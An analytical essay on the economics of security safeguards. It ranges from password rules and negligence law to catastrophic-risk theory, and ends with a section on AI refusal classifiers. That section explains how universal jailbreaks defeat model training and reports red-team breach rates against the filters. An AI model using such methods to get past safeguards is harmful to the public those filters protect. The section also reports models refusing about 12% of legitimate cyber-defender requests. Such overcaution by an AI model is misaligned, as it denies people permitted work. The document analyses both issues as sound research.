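| Net benefit to the shop | −$30,000 | $10,000 |
| Net benefit to everyone | $90,000 | −$60,000 |

The shop will skip the encryption and add the sign-in step, which is the wrong way round for the shop and its customers together.

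Making the shop pay for its customers' losses corrects only one of these mistakes. The shop would then gain $90,000 from encryption. But its gain from the sign-in step would also rise, from $10,000 to $90,000, even though the step would still leave everyone combined $60,000 worse off. The shop also needs a reason to care about its customers' time. If the step drove away customers who brought in more than $10,000 of profit a year, the shop would drop it without any change in the law.

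Customers would find it harder to punish the missing encryption, because they can't see it. Anderson compared security products to used cars. If half the cars in a market are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and the price falls to $1,000. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2022), a model published by the Bank of Canada, likewise finds that firms spend too little when clients can't observe their spending. In the model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of security or by moving losses from clients to firms.

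The American card industry provides some evidence that fraud falls when losses are moved to the party that skipped a safeguard. In October 2015 the card networks began making whichever party had not adopted chip cards, the shop or the card's issuer, pay for in-person counterfeit fraud. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu, 2026) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell 43% over a year at shops that accepted chips. The overall benefit was smaller than these figures suggest, because criminals moved to online fraud, where a chip doesn't help.

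Firms can also spend too much on safeguards when they ignore the effects on others. A safeguard that only sends a thief to the company next door shifts the loss to that company without reducing the total.

### The security budget with outside losses

Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model of security spending left out losses to outsiders, which they added in 2015 with Lucyshyn and Zhou. The best amount for a firm to spend depends on its own expected loss, but the best amount for society also depends on everyone else's expected losses.

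In the earlier example, the firm has an expected loss of $500,000 and should spend $125,000. Suppose the same breaches would also cost outsiders an expected $625,000. Each dollar of security would then prevent more than twice as much harm, and the best budget would rise to $250,000. A firm that ignores outsiders' losses will still spend only $125,000, which leaves the firm and outsiders together $62,500 worse off than the larger budget would.

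The 37% ceiling now applies to the combined loss, so it rises from $184,000 to about $414,000. The ceiling rises by 37% of the outside loss, but the best spend can rise by more. If the firm's own expected loss were only $125,000, it should spend nothing when counting only that loss. Adding an outside loss of $156,250 would justify spending $62,500, or 40% of the outside loss.

*The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) accepts that private firms may rationally underinvest in cybersecurity because others bear part of the loss from an attack. A regulator needs an estimate of the losses to others to correct this, and few such estimates exist.

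### What breaches cost other people

Alkarmi and colleagues combined six waves of a US survey of identity theft with a list of data breaches from 2008 to 2021. For each victim, they added up stolen money that nobody refunded, legal fees, the value of time spent sorting out the problem and the cost of treatment for distress. In 2021 dollars, the average total per victim fell from $1,110 in 2008 to $296 in 2021, though a 2016 redesign of the survey may explain part of the fall.

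They then compared the number of victims before and after 19 breaches, or clusters of breaches, that exposed at least 10 million records. After a delay of a month or two, to allow people time to discover the theft, the number of victims rose by roughly 175,000 to 190,000 a month. They found no significant rise after months without such a breach. For three well-known cases, they compared what the company paid in settlements with a low estimate, based on the six months after that delay, and a high estimate, based on a projection over several years.

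| Breach | Low estimate | High estimate | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland Payment Systems, 2009 | $593 million | $179 billion | $107 million |
| Target, 2013 | $306 million | $4.1 billion | $18.5 million |
| Equifax, 2017 | $264 million | $1.7 billion | up to $700 million |

The high estimate for Heartland can't be right, because it implies 172 million victims from a breach of about 130 million records. The low estimates are also unreliable, because they attribute the whole rise in victims to one breach when identity theft was growing anyway. There was no survey between 2008 and 2012, so the monthly figures around the Heartland breach probably come from interpolation. Steady growth between those two surveys would by itself add roughly 60,000 victims a month over the interval that Alkarmi and colleagues compared. That is about two-thirds of the 89,000 they attributed to Heartland.

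The Target comparison counts only the company's settlement with state governments and leaves out settlements with customers, banks and card networks. Equifax may have paid more than the short-term harm, but the breach exposed Social Security numbers, which thieves can use for years. The study makes it plausible that some companies pay for only part of the harm they cause, but its multiples are too uncertain to use for setting a fine.

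### Blame and lost time

Externalities also exist inside a firm. The one-minute sign-in check at the 200-person firm costs $19,000 a year more than it saves, mainly because it takes up $44,000 of staff time. That time doesn't come out of the security manager's budget, so to the manager the check appears to gain $25,000, from $15,000 of spending and $40,000 of prevented losses. The manager can also expect blame if a break-in happens after the check is dropped, but is unlikely to be blamed for the 733 hours of staff time it uses each year.

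Anderson described a related habit among managers, who often buy a well-known supplier's products despite knowing they are second-rate. If something goes wrong, the famous name protects the manager's job, and company lawyers praise the purchase as due diligence.

Firms' purchases after an attack fit this account but don't prove it. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size and industry, and compared the security products each group had in 2018 and 2022. At the time, NIST divided security work into five functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them. On average, the attacked organisations went from covering 1.5 of these functions to 2.4, and the others went from 1.5 to 1.9. The attacked group also added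 about 1.5 more products than the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

Attacked organisations moved more towards the largest suppliers and those that sell several kinds of product. Their managers could have been trying to avoid blame or to get broad protection quickly. The data list products, not spending, so they can't show whether these organisations spent too little before the attack or too much afterwards.

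Chief executives, at least, seem to keep their jobs after breaches. An article in CFO describes a study by Bianchi and Tosun of breaches at 41 listed American companies between 2004 and 2016. The companies typically invested more in the existing chief executive instead of firing the management. This only slightly weakens the argument that fear of blame keeps poor safeguards in place, since a security manager may be easier to dismiss than a chief executive.

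### Checklists and who pays the examiner

A manager who follows a checklist can defend the decision even if they misjudged the risk. Hajizada and colleagues cite a 2018 set of case studies in which firms often invested in security to meet compliance obligations and learned only haphazardly whether the investments worked. They also cite a study of Finnish security managers who chose products by following other firms.

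The value of a security certificate depends on who pays for the evaluation. Under the US government's Orange Book, an early standard for secure computers, the government evaluated the products it would itself rely on. Under the European equivalent, the seller paid a commercial laboratory, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement. Sellers could look for the laboratory that charged least or asked the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the Common Criteria unsatisfactory in all of them. He added that a certificate could even harm a user, because a court might be less willing to order the release of a certified product's documentation to someone fighting a forged digital signature.

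Audits can still help if a firm would otherwise spend too little on security. *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* reports a survey in which treating security as part of the controls over financial reporting led firms to invest more, though they may not have spent the extra money well.

### Which websites demand strong passwords

Password rules show how much an organisation's choice of safeguards depends on whether it is harmed by the friction they cause. In *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, Florêncio and Herley (2010) worked out the weakest kind of password that each of 75 websites would accept. They measured strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possible passwords. A password of six digits has 19.9 bits, and one of eight characters mixing digits with capital and small letters has 47.6.

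Password rules were stricter at sites whose users could not go elsewhere. The median minimum strength at those sites was 41.5 bits, compared with 19.9 bits at sites whose users could leave. Sites with more users, more valuable accounts or more attacks did not have stricter rules. PayPal, the favourite target of phishers, accepted 27 bits, while the US government's job site required more than 52. Florêncio and Herley concluded that the strictest sites had no greater need for security but were better insulated from the consequences of annoying people.

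The investment company Fidelity managed $1.4 trillion and promised to refund any unauthorised loss, yet it accepted six-digit passwords. A company that bears the losses from both fraud and lost business has reason to weigh one against the other, and Fidelity evidently thought that other defences, such as limits on guessing, were enough.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Most of the sites without competitors belonged to governments and universities, which may have followed the same official guidelines. Large companies can also afford fraud detection that universities may lack, so they may rely less on strong passwords. But the result has held up fairly well. Mayer, Kirchner and Volkamer (2017), in *A Second Look at Password Composition Policies in the Wild*, checked 70 of the same sites in 2016 and found that those with competitors still had weaker rules. Among the 67 German sites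 they also examined, user choice was the only one of nine features that predicted strictness, and banks had the weakest rules of any category, with a median of 16.6 bits.

Websites that compete for users can still keep poor safeguards and skip good ones. Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan's *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* examined 120 of the most popular sites and found that 75% let users choose the most common passwords, while 45% required particular types of character, which burdens users for little benefit. Blocking common passwords would bother only the people who pick them. Some sites may never have revisited an old decision. Help Net Security's *Many popular websites still cling to password creation policies from 1985* describes another study, in which 42.1% of sites still followed guidance that NIST issued in 2004 and replaced in 2017.

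### Security theater

Princeton University's *Password Policies* suggests that organisations may also keep strict-looking rules because they reassure users, even when the rules are ineffective. Schneier calls such measures security theater, because they make people feel safer without making them safer. His example, quoted in Mother Jones' *Bruce Schneier on security theater vs. real security*, is office buildings where a guard checks visitors' photo ID, although nobody has explained how having one makes a visitor less dangerous. He argued that frightened people want their leaders to act, and that politicians naturally respond with something visible.

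Schneier (2007) later defended some security theatre. *In Praise of Security Theater* describes a maternity ward where every baby wore an ankle tag that set off an alarm at the door. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or roughly 1 in 375,000 births. If a tag cost $5 per baby (an illustrative price) and stopped every abduction, each one prevented would cost about $1.9 million. But if the average parent would pay $5 for the peace of mind, the tags are worth having even if they prevent nothing.

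Reassurance can prevent physical harm too. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of one of his talks, gives the example of people who avoid flying when it is safer than the alternatives. A visible check that provides no direct security still makes them safer if it persuades them to fly.

This defence works only where people are more afraid than they should be. An audience member at the talk pointed out that if the danger grows, people may still feel safe and underestimate it. Where people already worry too little, reassurance does harm from the start. A user who trusts a password because it contains a capital letter and a symbol may see no need for a second proof of identity, and that added loss should count against the password rule in the test. The reassurance must also outweigh the friction. An ankle tag takes no effort from the parents, but a password rule takes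 up users' time at every site that has one.

### Negligence, unfairness and insurance

The law can make an organisation count other people's losses. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, the source of Judge Hand's negligence formula, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand held the barge's owner partly responsible, because keeping someone aboard during working hours would have been a small burden compared with the risk. The formula counts harm to others, so it comes close to society's test. Under it, the online shop would be negligent if it left the records unencrypted, because spending $60,000 would prevent $120,000 of losses to customers.

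Hand had also ruled, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), that tugboat owners could be negligent for not carrying radios even though most of the industry did without them. Copying other firms is therefore not a complete defence.

Negligence law works less well for data breaches than for barge accidents, because a victim has to show which company leaked the data, and a loss of a few hundred dollars seldom justifies a lawsuit. *Economic Justice via Public Insurance* argues that existing law does far too little to prevent or compensate for the harm from breaches. Legal pressure also favours adding safeguards over removing them, since a victim can sue over a missing safeguard but nobody sues over losing six minutes to one.

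The US Federal Trade Commission uses a test that can take account of both. Under a 1994 law, it may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), which concerned a hotel company that hackers had broken into three times, a federal appeals court described this as a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the probability and size of the harm against the costs to consumers of stronger security. Those costs could include higher prices and, on a natural reading, friction.

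A general test gives firms little idea of what to do. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another appeals court threw out an order requiring a laboratory to maintain reasonable security, because the order was too vague to enforce. A regulator can avoid that problem by listing specific safeguards, but the list will go out of date, as the password rules did.

Insurers also list safeguards they require, and many now refuse to cover a firm without multi-factor login. They can enforce this condition after a loss. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy of an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use multi-factor login but used it only to protect its firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy. An insurer cares about the claims it pays, so it has little reason to consider employees' time or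 harm to outsiders that never becomes a claim. A required safeguard may also reduce risk less than expected, as the weak result for multi-factor login in Marsh's claims data suggests.

### Japan's star ratings and the pull of the minimum

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry announced a plan in December 2025 to rate companies' security from three to five stars, so that large firms can check their suppliers. A company can get three stars by declaring that it meets basic standards, if a security expert confirms it. Four stars require certification by an outside body, and five stars are for fields such as defence.

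*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, by Kanai and Matsuura, extends the Gordon-Loeb model to predict how firms would respond to the rating system. In the model, a higher rating brings in business and reduces a firm's expected losses, partly because attackers can see the rating and may go elsewhere. As more of the market adopts the scheme, firms without stars lose customers. In the main simulation, firms seek three stars once 11% of the market has adopted the scheme, four at 66% and five at 98%.

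The 66% threshold for moving from three stars to four depends on a few invented numbers. In the model's units of money, the fourth star raises the cost from 60,000 to 75,000 but prevents only about 1,700 more of the firm's own losses, so extra deals must cover the remaining 13,300. In a market that has fully adopted the scheme, the fourth star brings 20 more deals worth 1,000 each. A firm therefore moves up once 20,000 multiplied by the adopted share of the market exceeds 13,300, which happens at about 66%.

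Kanai and Matsuura then cut the cost of three stars to 50,000, as a government might do to attract small firms. More firms join early, but none ever moves up to four. The fourth star now costs a firm 25,000 more than three stars and prevents about 4,400 more in losses, which leaves a net cost of 20,600. The extra deals it brings are worth at most 20,000. Kanai and Matsuura call this the "checkbox compliance trap". They expect legal penalties to have the same weakness, because a penalty gives a firm no reason to go beyond the minimum.

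A small change in the numbers could alter this prediction. If the fourth star brought 21 extra deals instead of 20, firms would move up once adoption reached 98%. The simulation also assumes that a cheaper rank protects less, whereas a real subsidy lowers the price without reducing protection, as Kanai and Matsuura acknowledge. Such a subsidy would give firms even more reason to stop at three stars. A government could avoid this by paying the same amount to firms that obtain four stars, which would keep the difference in cost at 15,000.

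However, stopping at three stars may not be a mistake. Extra deals are a good reason for a firm to seek the fourth star, but society gains little if the firm only takes them from a rival. Leaving aside the deals, the fourth star in the main simulation costs 15,000 and prevents losses of 1,700. It is worth having only if it also prevents at least 13,300 of losses to others, such as customers whose networks an attacker could reach through the firm. The model leaves out those losses, although the scheme is meant to protect the rest of the supply chain.

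## Does the reasoning hold when the worst loss is catastrophic?

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their budget model, along with national and public assets, because the model assumes a risk-neutral firm. Such a firm would see no difference between an investment that earns either $40,000 or $60,000, with equal chances, and one that either gains $200,000 or loses $100,000, because both average $50,000. That is reasonable for a firm that makes many such bets, but not for one that a $100,000 loss would bankrupt, since it might not survive to collect later gains. Gordon and Loeb noted that people facing a catastrophic loss would rather pay its expected value for certain than run the risk.

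### How often would attacks have to happen?

Nobody has enough records to estimate the chance of another attack like those of 11 September 2001. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, instead calculated how often attacks would have to occur for a safeguard to pay. This resembles the required effectiveness used for the sign-in check, but the unknown is now the frequency of attacks:

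break-even attack frequency = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of attacks stopped)

They put the loss from one hijacked airliner flown into a building at $50 billion, between $10 billion for an attack like the one on the Pentagon and $100 billion for one like those on the World Trade Center. They assumed that existing measures foil 93% of hijackings. Eleven checks before boarding each had a 10% chance of catching the hijackers, hardened cockpit doors stopped 75% of those who got past the checks, and passengers and crew raised the total slightly. Each row below shows what one more safeguard would add.

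| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Extra hijackings foiled | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second barrier in front of the cockpit | $13.5 million | 5% | once in 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | once in 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |

The marshals add so little because Stewart and Mueller assumed they would be on only 10% of hijacked flights. Even the 1% is rounded up from a best estimate of 0.6%. Without the rounding, marshals break even at about four attempts a year. That count includes every attempt that would succeed if there were no security at all. The other measures would stop most of these, leaving about one every four years for a marshal to deal with, which is still far more than the record suggests.

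The second barrier, which protects the cockpit while its door is open, looks even more cost-effective on later figures. Stewart and Mueller assumed it would cost $200 million to fit the whole US fleet. The Congressional Research Service (2023) reported an estimate of about $71 million, and said that a new rule would require the barriers on new airliners from summer 2025.

Stewart and Mueller (2008) compared air marshals with hardened cockpit doors by cost per life saved in an earlier paper, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*. They assumed that without the new security, an attack on the scale of 2001 would happen every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year. They credited checks before boarding with half of the risk reduction and split the other half equally between doors, marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew. They cut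 the marshals' share to a tenth of that because so few flights carry one. On these assumptions, the doors cost $40 million a year and prevented 16.67% of the deaths, or $800,000 per life saved. The marshals cost $900 million a year and prevented 1.67%, or $180 million per life saved. US regulators typically accepted $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

The equal split is a guess, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. The doors would meet the $10 million limit if they prevented only 1.33% of the deaths, while the marshals would have to prevent 30%. Under the 2013 assumptions, doors at $40 million a year break even at about one attempt every 250 years.

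Deterrence is harder to account for. If marshals discourage hijackers from trying, they are partly responsible for the small number of attempts, so that number can't count as evidence against them. Marshals would pay for themselves if every 42 years they deterred one attack that would otherwise have succeeded and caused $50 billion in losses. However, they raise a hijacker's chance of failure only from 93% to 94%, so they would deter few hijackers who judged the odds correctly and were willing to accept a 93% chance of failure. They could deter more if hijackers overestimated how many flights carried a marshal.

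Safeguards can also divert attackers to other targets. If each attack the doors stopped led to $10 billion of damage somewhere else, the doors would save $40 billion per attack instead of $50 billion, and their break-even frequency would rise to one attempt in 200 years. If the damage elsewhere were just as great, the doors would save nothing. Stewart and Mueller accepted that terrorists may adapt, but cited research finding that many plan badly and choose targets almost at random. They also noted that hijackers who got into the cockpit could use the hardened door to keep everyone else out.

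### Four decision rules for one plant

Stewart and Mueller used expected values because governments can absorb losses that would ruin a person or a firm. Other decision rules give different answers. Suppose a company worth $100 million runs a chemical plant that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding each year. An explosion would cost $90 million, all of it compensation the company would owe to people nearby. A safeguard would eliminate the risk. How much is it worth per year?

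The expected loss is $90,000 a year, so a risk-neutral company would pay up to that amount to eliminate the risk. A risk-averse company would pay more, because each dollar matters more when it has fewer left. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient, η. When η is 1, every halving of wealth reduces welfare by the same amount, and when η is 2, each halving reduces it by twice as much as the one before.

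British law requires employers to reduce a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has no formula for gross disproportion. As rules of thumb, its divisions accept costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high risks to the public.

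A strict precautionary rule requires the company to prevent any possible catastrophe, however unlikely. Milder versions only rule out using uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, so they don't give a figure for how much to spend.

| Rule | Most the company should pay per year |
|---|---|
| Expected value | $90,000 |
| Risk aversion, η = 1 | $230,000 |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 3 | $270,000 |
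| Risk aversion, η = 2 | $892,000 |
| Gross disproportion, factor of 10 | $900,000 |
| Strict precaution | no limit short of closing the plant |

A safeguard that costs $60,000 a year would pass every rule. At $200,000 it would fail the expected-value test, and at $2 million it would pass only under strict precaution. If the chance of an explosion turned out to be 1 in 100,000, the spending limit under every rule except strict precaution would fall roughly a hundredfold.

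Risk aversion and gross disproportion give similar figures here, but for different reasons. If a company worth $10 billion owned the same plant, the loss would barely threaten the company, which would pay only slightly more than $90,000 with η at 1. The limits under gross disproportion would stay the same, because that rule is meant to protect the people near the plant, not the owner's wealth.

Even a factor of ten may not justify much spending. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Removing that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283 at 2003 values, so with a factor of ten the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

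The checklist also tells employers to leave out costs to other people, such as members of the public. This may matter little for a blast wall, but it would matter a great deal for security. A gross disproportion test that ignored customers' time would require the online shop's extra sign-in step, even though the step leaves the shop and its customers together worse off. SHP, a trade publication, reports that the judge Lord Mance criticised the gross disproportion test in a later case, *Baker*.

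### When the average depends on losses nobody has seen

All of these rules except strict precaution need an expected loss. For some risks, records can't supply one. Many losses follow a Pareto distribution, at least among the largest cases. The chance that a loss exceeds *x* is then

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

where *m* is the smallest loss counted and α, the tail index, measures how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites two studies that put α for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7.

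Suppose α is 0.65 and every incident costs at least $1 million. A loss ten times as large is only about 4.5 times as rare, so larger losses add more to the average than smaller ones. Real losses have a limit, and the average depends on how high it is. If no incident can cost more than $100 million, the average is about $12 million. If the limit is $10 billion, the average is about $70 million, and losses above $100 million account for nearly 90% of it. Yet more than a third of firms with 20 incidents on record would never have had a loss above $100 million.

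This affects which safeguards are worth buying. With the $10 billion limit, halving the number of incidents halves the expected loss, but a safeguard that kept every incident below $100 million would reduce it by 82%. Dividing a network into isolated parts might therefore be worth more than making it harder to break into.

Studies disagree about whether cyber losses have a finite average. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that they mostly had infinite averages, whatever the industry. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, studied complaints to the French Gendarmerie and found a heavy tail but a finite average. The two datasets may cover different victims, since police complaints could include many small losses that a list of corporate disasters would omit.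 A firm should therefore test its decision under several assumed limits on the largest loss before relying on any one average.

### Weitzman's theorem and Nordhaus's reply

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the possibility of catastrophe can overwhelm a cost-benefit calculation even when plenty of data exist. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption about two centuries from now. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. The value of the extra unit is

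β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Here f(y) is the probability density of *y*, β is a discount for time, and η is the coefficient of risk aversion. As consumption approaches zero, *y* falls towards minus infinity and e^(−ηy) grows exponentially, because an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have almost nothing.

If *y* follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the probability of disaster shrinks faster than e^(−ηy) grows, so the total is finite. But scientists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for error in that estimate turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, which has a much fatter tail. The probability of disaster then shrinks too slowly, and the total is infinite. More observations thin the tail, but never enough to make the total finite, because disasters are too rare to provide much data. Weitzman called this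 result the dismal theorem.

He made the total finite by placing a very large but limited value on the survival of civilisation, much as regulators place a value on a human life, so he did not conclude that society should spend everything on preventing climate change. The answer then depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. In one of his examples, a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life justifies giving up about 83% of consumption.

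Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions, including that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of extinction when preventing them would be ruinously expensive.

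Nordhaus also doubted that the tail is fat enough. In a simplified version of the model, where the tail of consumption losses follows a Pareto distribution, the total is infinite only if η is greater than 1 plus the tail index. He estimated a tail index of about 4.2 from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Using a rounder figure of 3, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But for collapses of more than 70%, his estimate of the index was only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, and some of the data came from one country, Liberia. National recessions are also poor evidence about a disaster that strikes every country at once, so this part of his reply is weaker than the asteroid example.

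His most useful point for choosing safeguards is that the theorem leaves out policy. If no available measure could stop the largest asteroids, the enormous loss they might cause should not affect the decision.

Nordhaus also suggested a practical check. A planner deciding how far from a fault line to allow building could first consider earthquakes with a yearly chance of at least 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01%. If the recommended distance soon stops changing, the planner can ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, the calculation has no stable answer.

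Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer to agreement than their mathematics suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his particular mathematics. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, agreed that extreme events need careful analysis and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies. Rare outcomes can add greatly to expected harm without making it infinite. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected harm from climate change to outcomes that climate scientists call "extremely unlikely", meaning a chance of 5% or less.

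### Limits on arguments from tiny probabilities

It is a mistake to ignore rare disasters, but also a mistake to let them justify any safeguard at all. A safeguard that lowers the yearly chance of a $1 quadrillion loss by one in a billion has an expected value of $1 million a year, but nobody can test whether it lowers the chance by that much or at all. Catastrophic losses can also justify extreme sacrifices when the probabilities are larger. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models extinction risk from advanced AI and finds that a planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Giving up 70% of the remainder to remove a second risk would leave people with 9% of their original consumption. Even if every such calculation is right, society can act on only a few of them and has to choose which.

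Comparing safeguards is often easier than putting a price on a catastrophe. When two safeguards prevent the same attack, the size of the loss cancels out. On Stewart and Mueller's figures, the second cockpit barrier costs about $2.7 million a year for each percentage point of hijackings it foils, and marshals cost $1.2 billion, so the barrier is the better purchase whether an attack costs $10 billion or $10 trillion. They also considered a plan to fit the barriers, double the budget for armed pilots and cut the marshals by three-quarters. Compared with that plan, keeping all the marshals would have cost another $900 million a year and foiled only 0.1% more hijackings.

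That comparison doesn't show when to stop, since even 0.1% is valuable if the loss is large enough. We also have to ask whether the $900 million would save more lives if spent elsewhere. A 1985 rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved in 1995 dollars, according to a table that Stewart and Mueller adapted. Measures that cheap may be scarce now, but one could cost far more and still save lives for much less than $180 million each.

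A reversible safeguard is more valuable when people expect to learn more about the threat. Suppose a company can rent a temporary safeguard for $5 million a year or build a permanent one for $100 million, and the two protect equally well. The threat has a 10% chance of being real, and two years of research will show whether it is. Renting first costs $10 million plus a 10% chance of paying $100 million, or $20 million on average, compared with $100 million for building at once. The advantage of renting disappears if the temporary safeguard can't prevent the irreversible harm. It also shrinks if nobody removes the safeguard once the threat proves false, as happened with many password rules.

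Weitzman noted that both failing to act on climate change and acting on it can be hard to reverse. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and money spent on unnecessary energy technology is hard to recover. He also asked how the worst outcomes of climate change compare with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

Safeguards can cause deaths as well as inconvenience. In 2005, US air marshals killed an unarmed passenger at a Florida airport, and none of the 59 arrests air marshals had made by 2008 involved terrorism. An analyst who counts a one-in-a-billion chance that a safeguard prevents a disaster should also count an equally small chance that it causes one. An AI system that refused every question about viruses might stop someone from starting a pandemic, but it might also delay a vaccine that would have ended one.

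## Are filters that refuse dangerous AI requests worth their false refusals?

Developers of AI models have to decide which questions about viruses their models should answer. They train the models to refuse dangerous requests, but some users get around the training with specially worded requests called jailbreaks. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore add a classifier, a separate model that sorts requests and answers into those to allow and those to block. The classifier uses computing power and also blocks some requests from people who mean no harm, a kind of false positive known as over-refusal.

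### How the filters work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals. They then used a language model to generate examples of each kind and trained two classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop it partway.

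Sharma and colleagues concentrated on stopping universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, rather than on stopping every harmful answer. They did so because someone without expertise can't check what the model says, and so needs reliable, detailed help with nearly every step of making a weapon. Suppose a process requires 20 answers and a filter has a 20% chance of blocking each one. If the blocks were independent, an attacker would get all 20 answers on the first try only about 1% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because a method that gets one answer through will probably get the rest through too.

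In automated tests, the classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts the system refused from 14% to over 95%. They also increased compute use by 23.7% and the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a two-stage version that needs less computing. A simple probe checks the main model's internal calculations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because it doesn't refuse anything itself, as with two-stage screening of security alarms. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%.

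### What the percentages measure

The 87% drop that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a net increase of only 19, from a filter that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the newer filter, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, flagged during a month-long trial on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues counted every flagged query, so a few may have been dangerous, although Anthropic calls these refusals of harmless queries.

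Cunningham and colleagues also compared their systems with one another. In that comparison, the previous generation had a refusal rate of 0.073%, which means refusals fell by about a third. One intermediate design had a lower refusal rate than the final one, 0.036%, but used about eight times as much computing.

The saving in computing is better established than the gain in security. The previous filter added 23.7% to computing, and the new one uses 3.5% as much as that, or about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 1%. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts against the new filter, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older system. At the older rate, they would be expected to find about four, but would find one or none about one time in nine by chance.

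A small percentage can still mean many refusals, since 0.05% of a billion exchanges is 500,000. The table below uses illustrative prices of one cent to run each exchange and $1 for each false refusal, which is two minutes of the user's time at $30 an hour. It counts every extra refusal as false.

| Per billion exchanges | 2025 filter | 2026 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $2.4 million | $0.1 million |
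| False refusals | 3.8 million | 500,000 |
| Cost of false refusals | $3.8 million | $0.5 million |
| Total | $6.2 million | $0.6 million |

To be worth its cost in preventing a $10 billion disaster, the 2026 version of the filter must lower the chance of that disaster by at least 6 in 100,000 for every billion exchanges. The 2025 version would have to lower it by 62 in 100,000. Nobody can measure changes that small, but the 2026 version is easier to justify because it is cheaper.

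### Who bears the cost

Someone who only asks for recipes will probably never notice the filter. But if it refuses 0.05% of all exchanges, and all those refusals fall on the 1% that concern chemistry or biology, it refuses 5% of the exchanges on those subjects. A chemist who asks ten questions a day would then be refused every other day on average.

Honest and dangerous requests overlap especially heavily in computer security, where defenders study the attacks that criminals use. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) studied 2,390 requests, all from defenders, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, including 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attack), 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 18.9%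 of those about responding to an incident. They refused no requests about reading logs.

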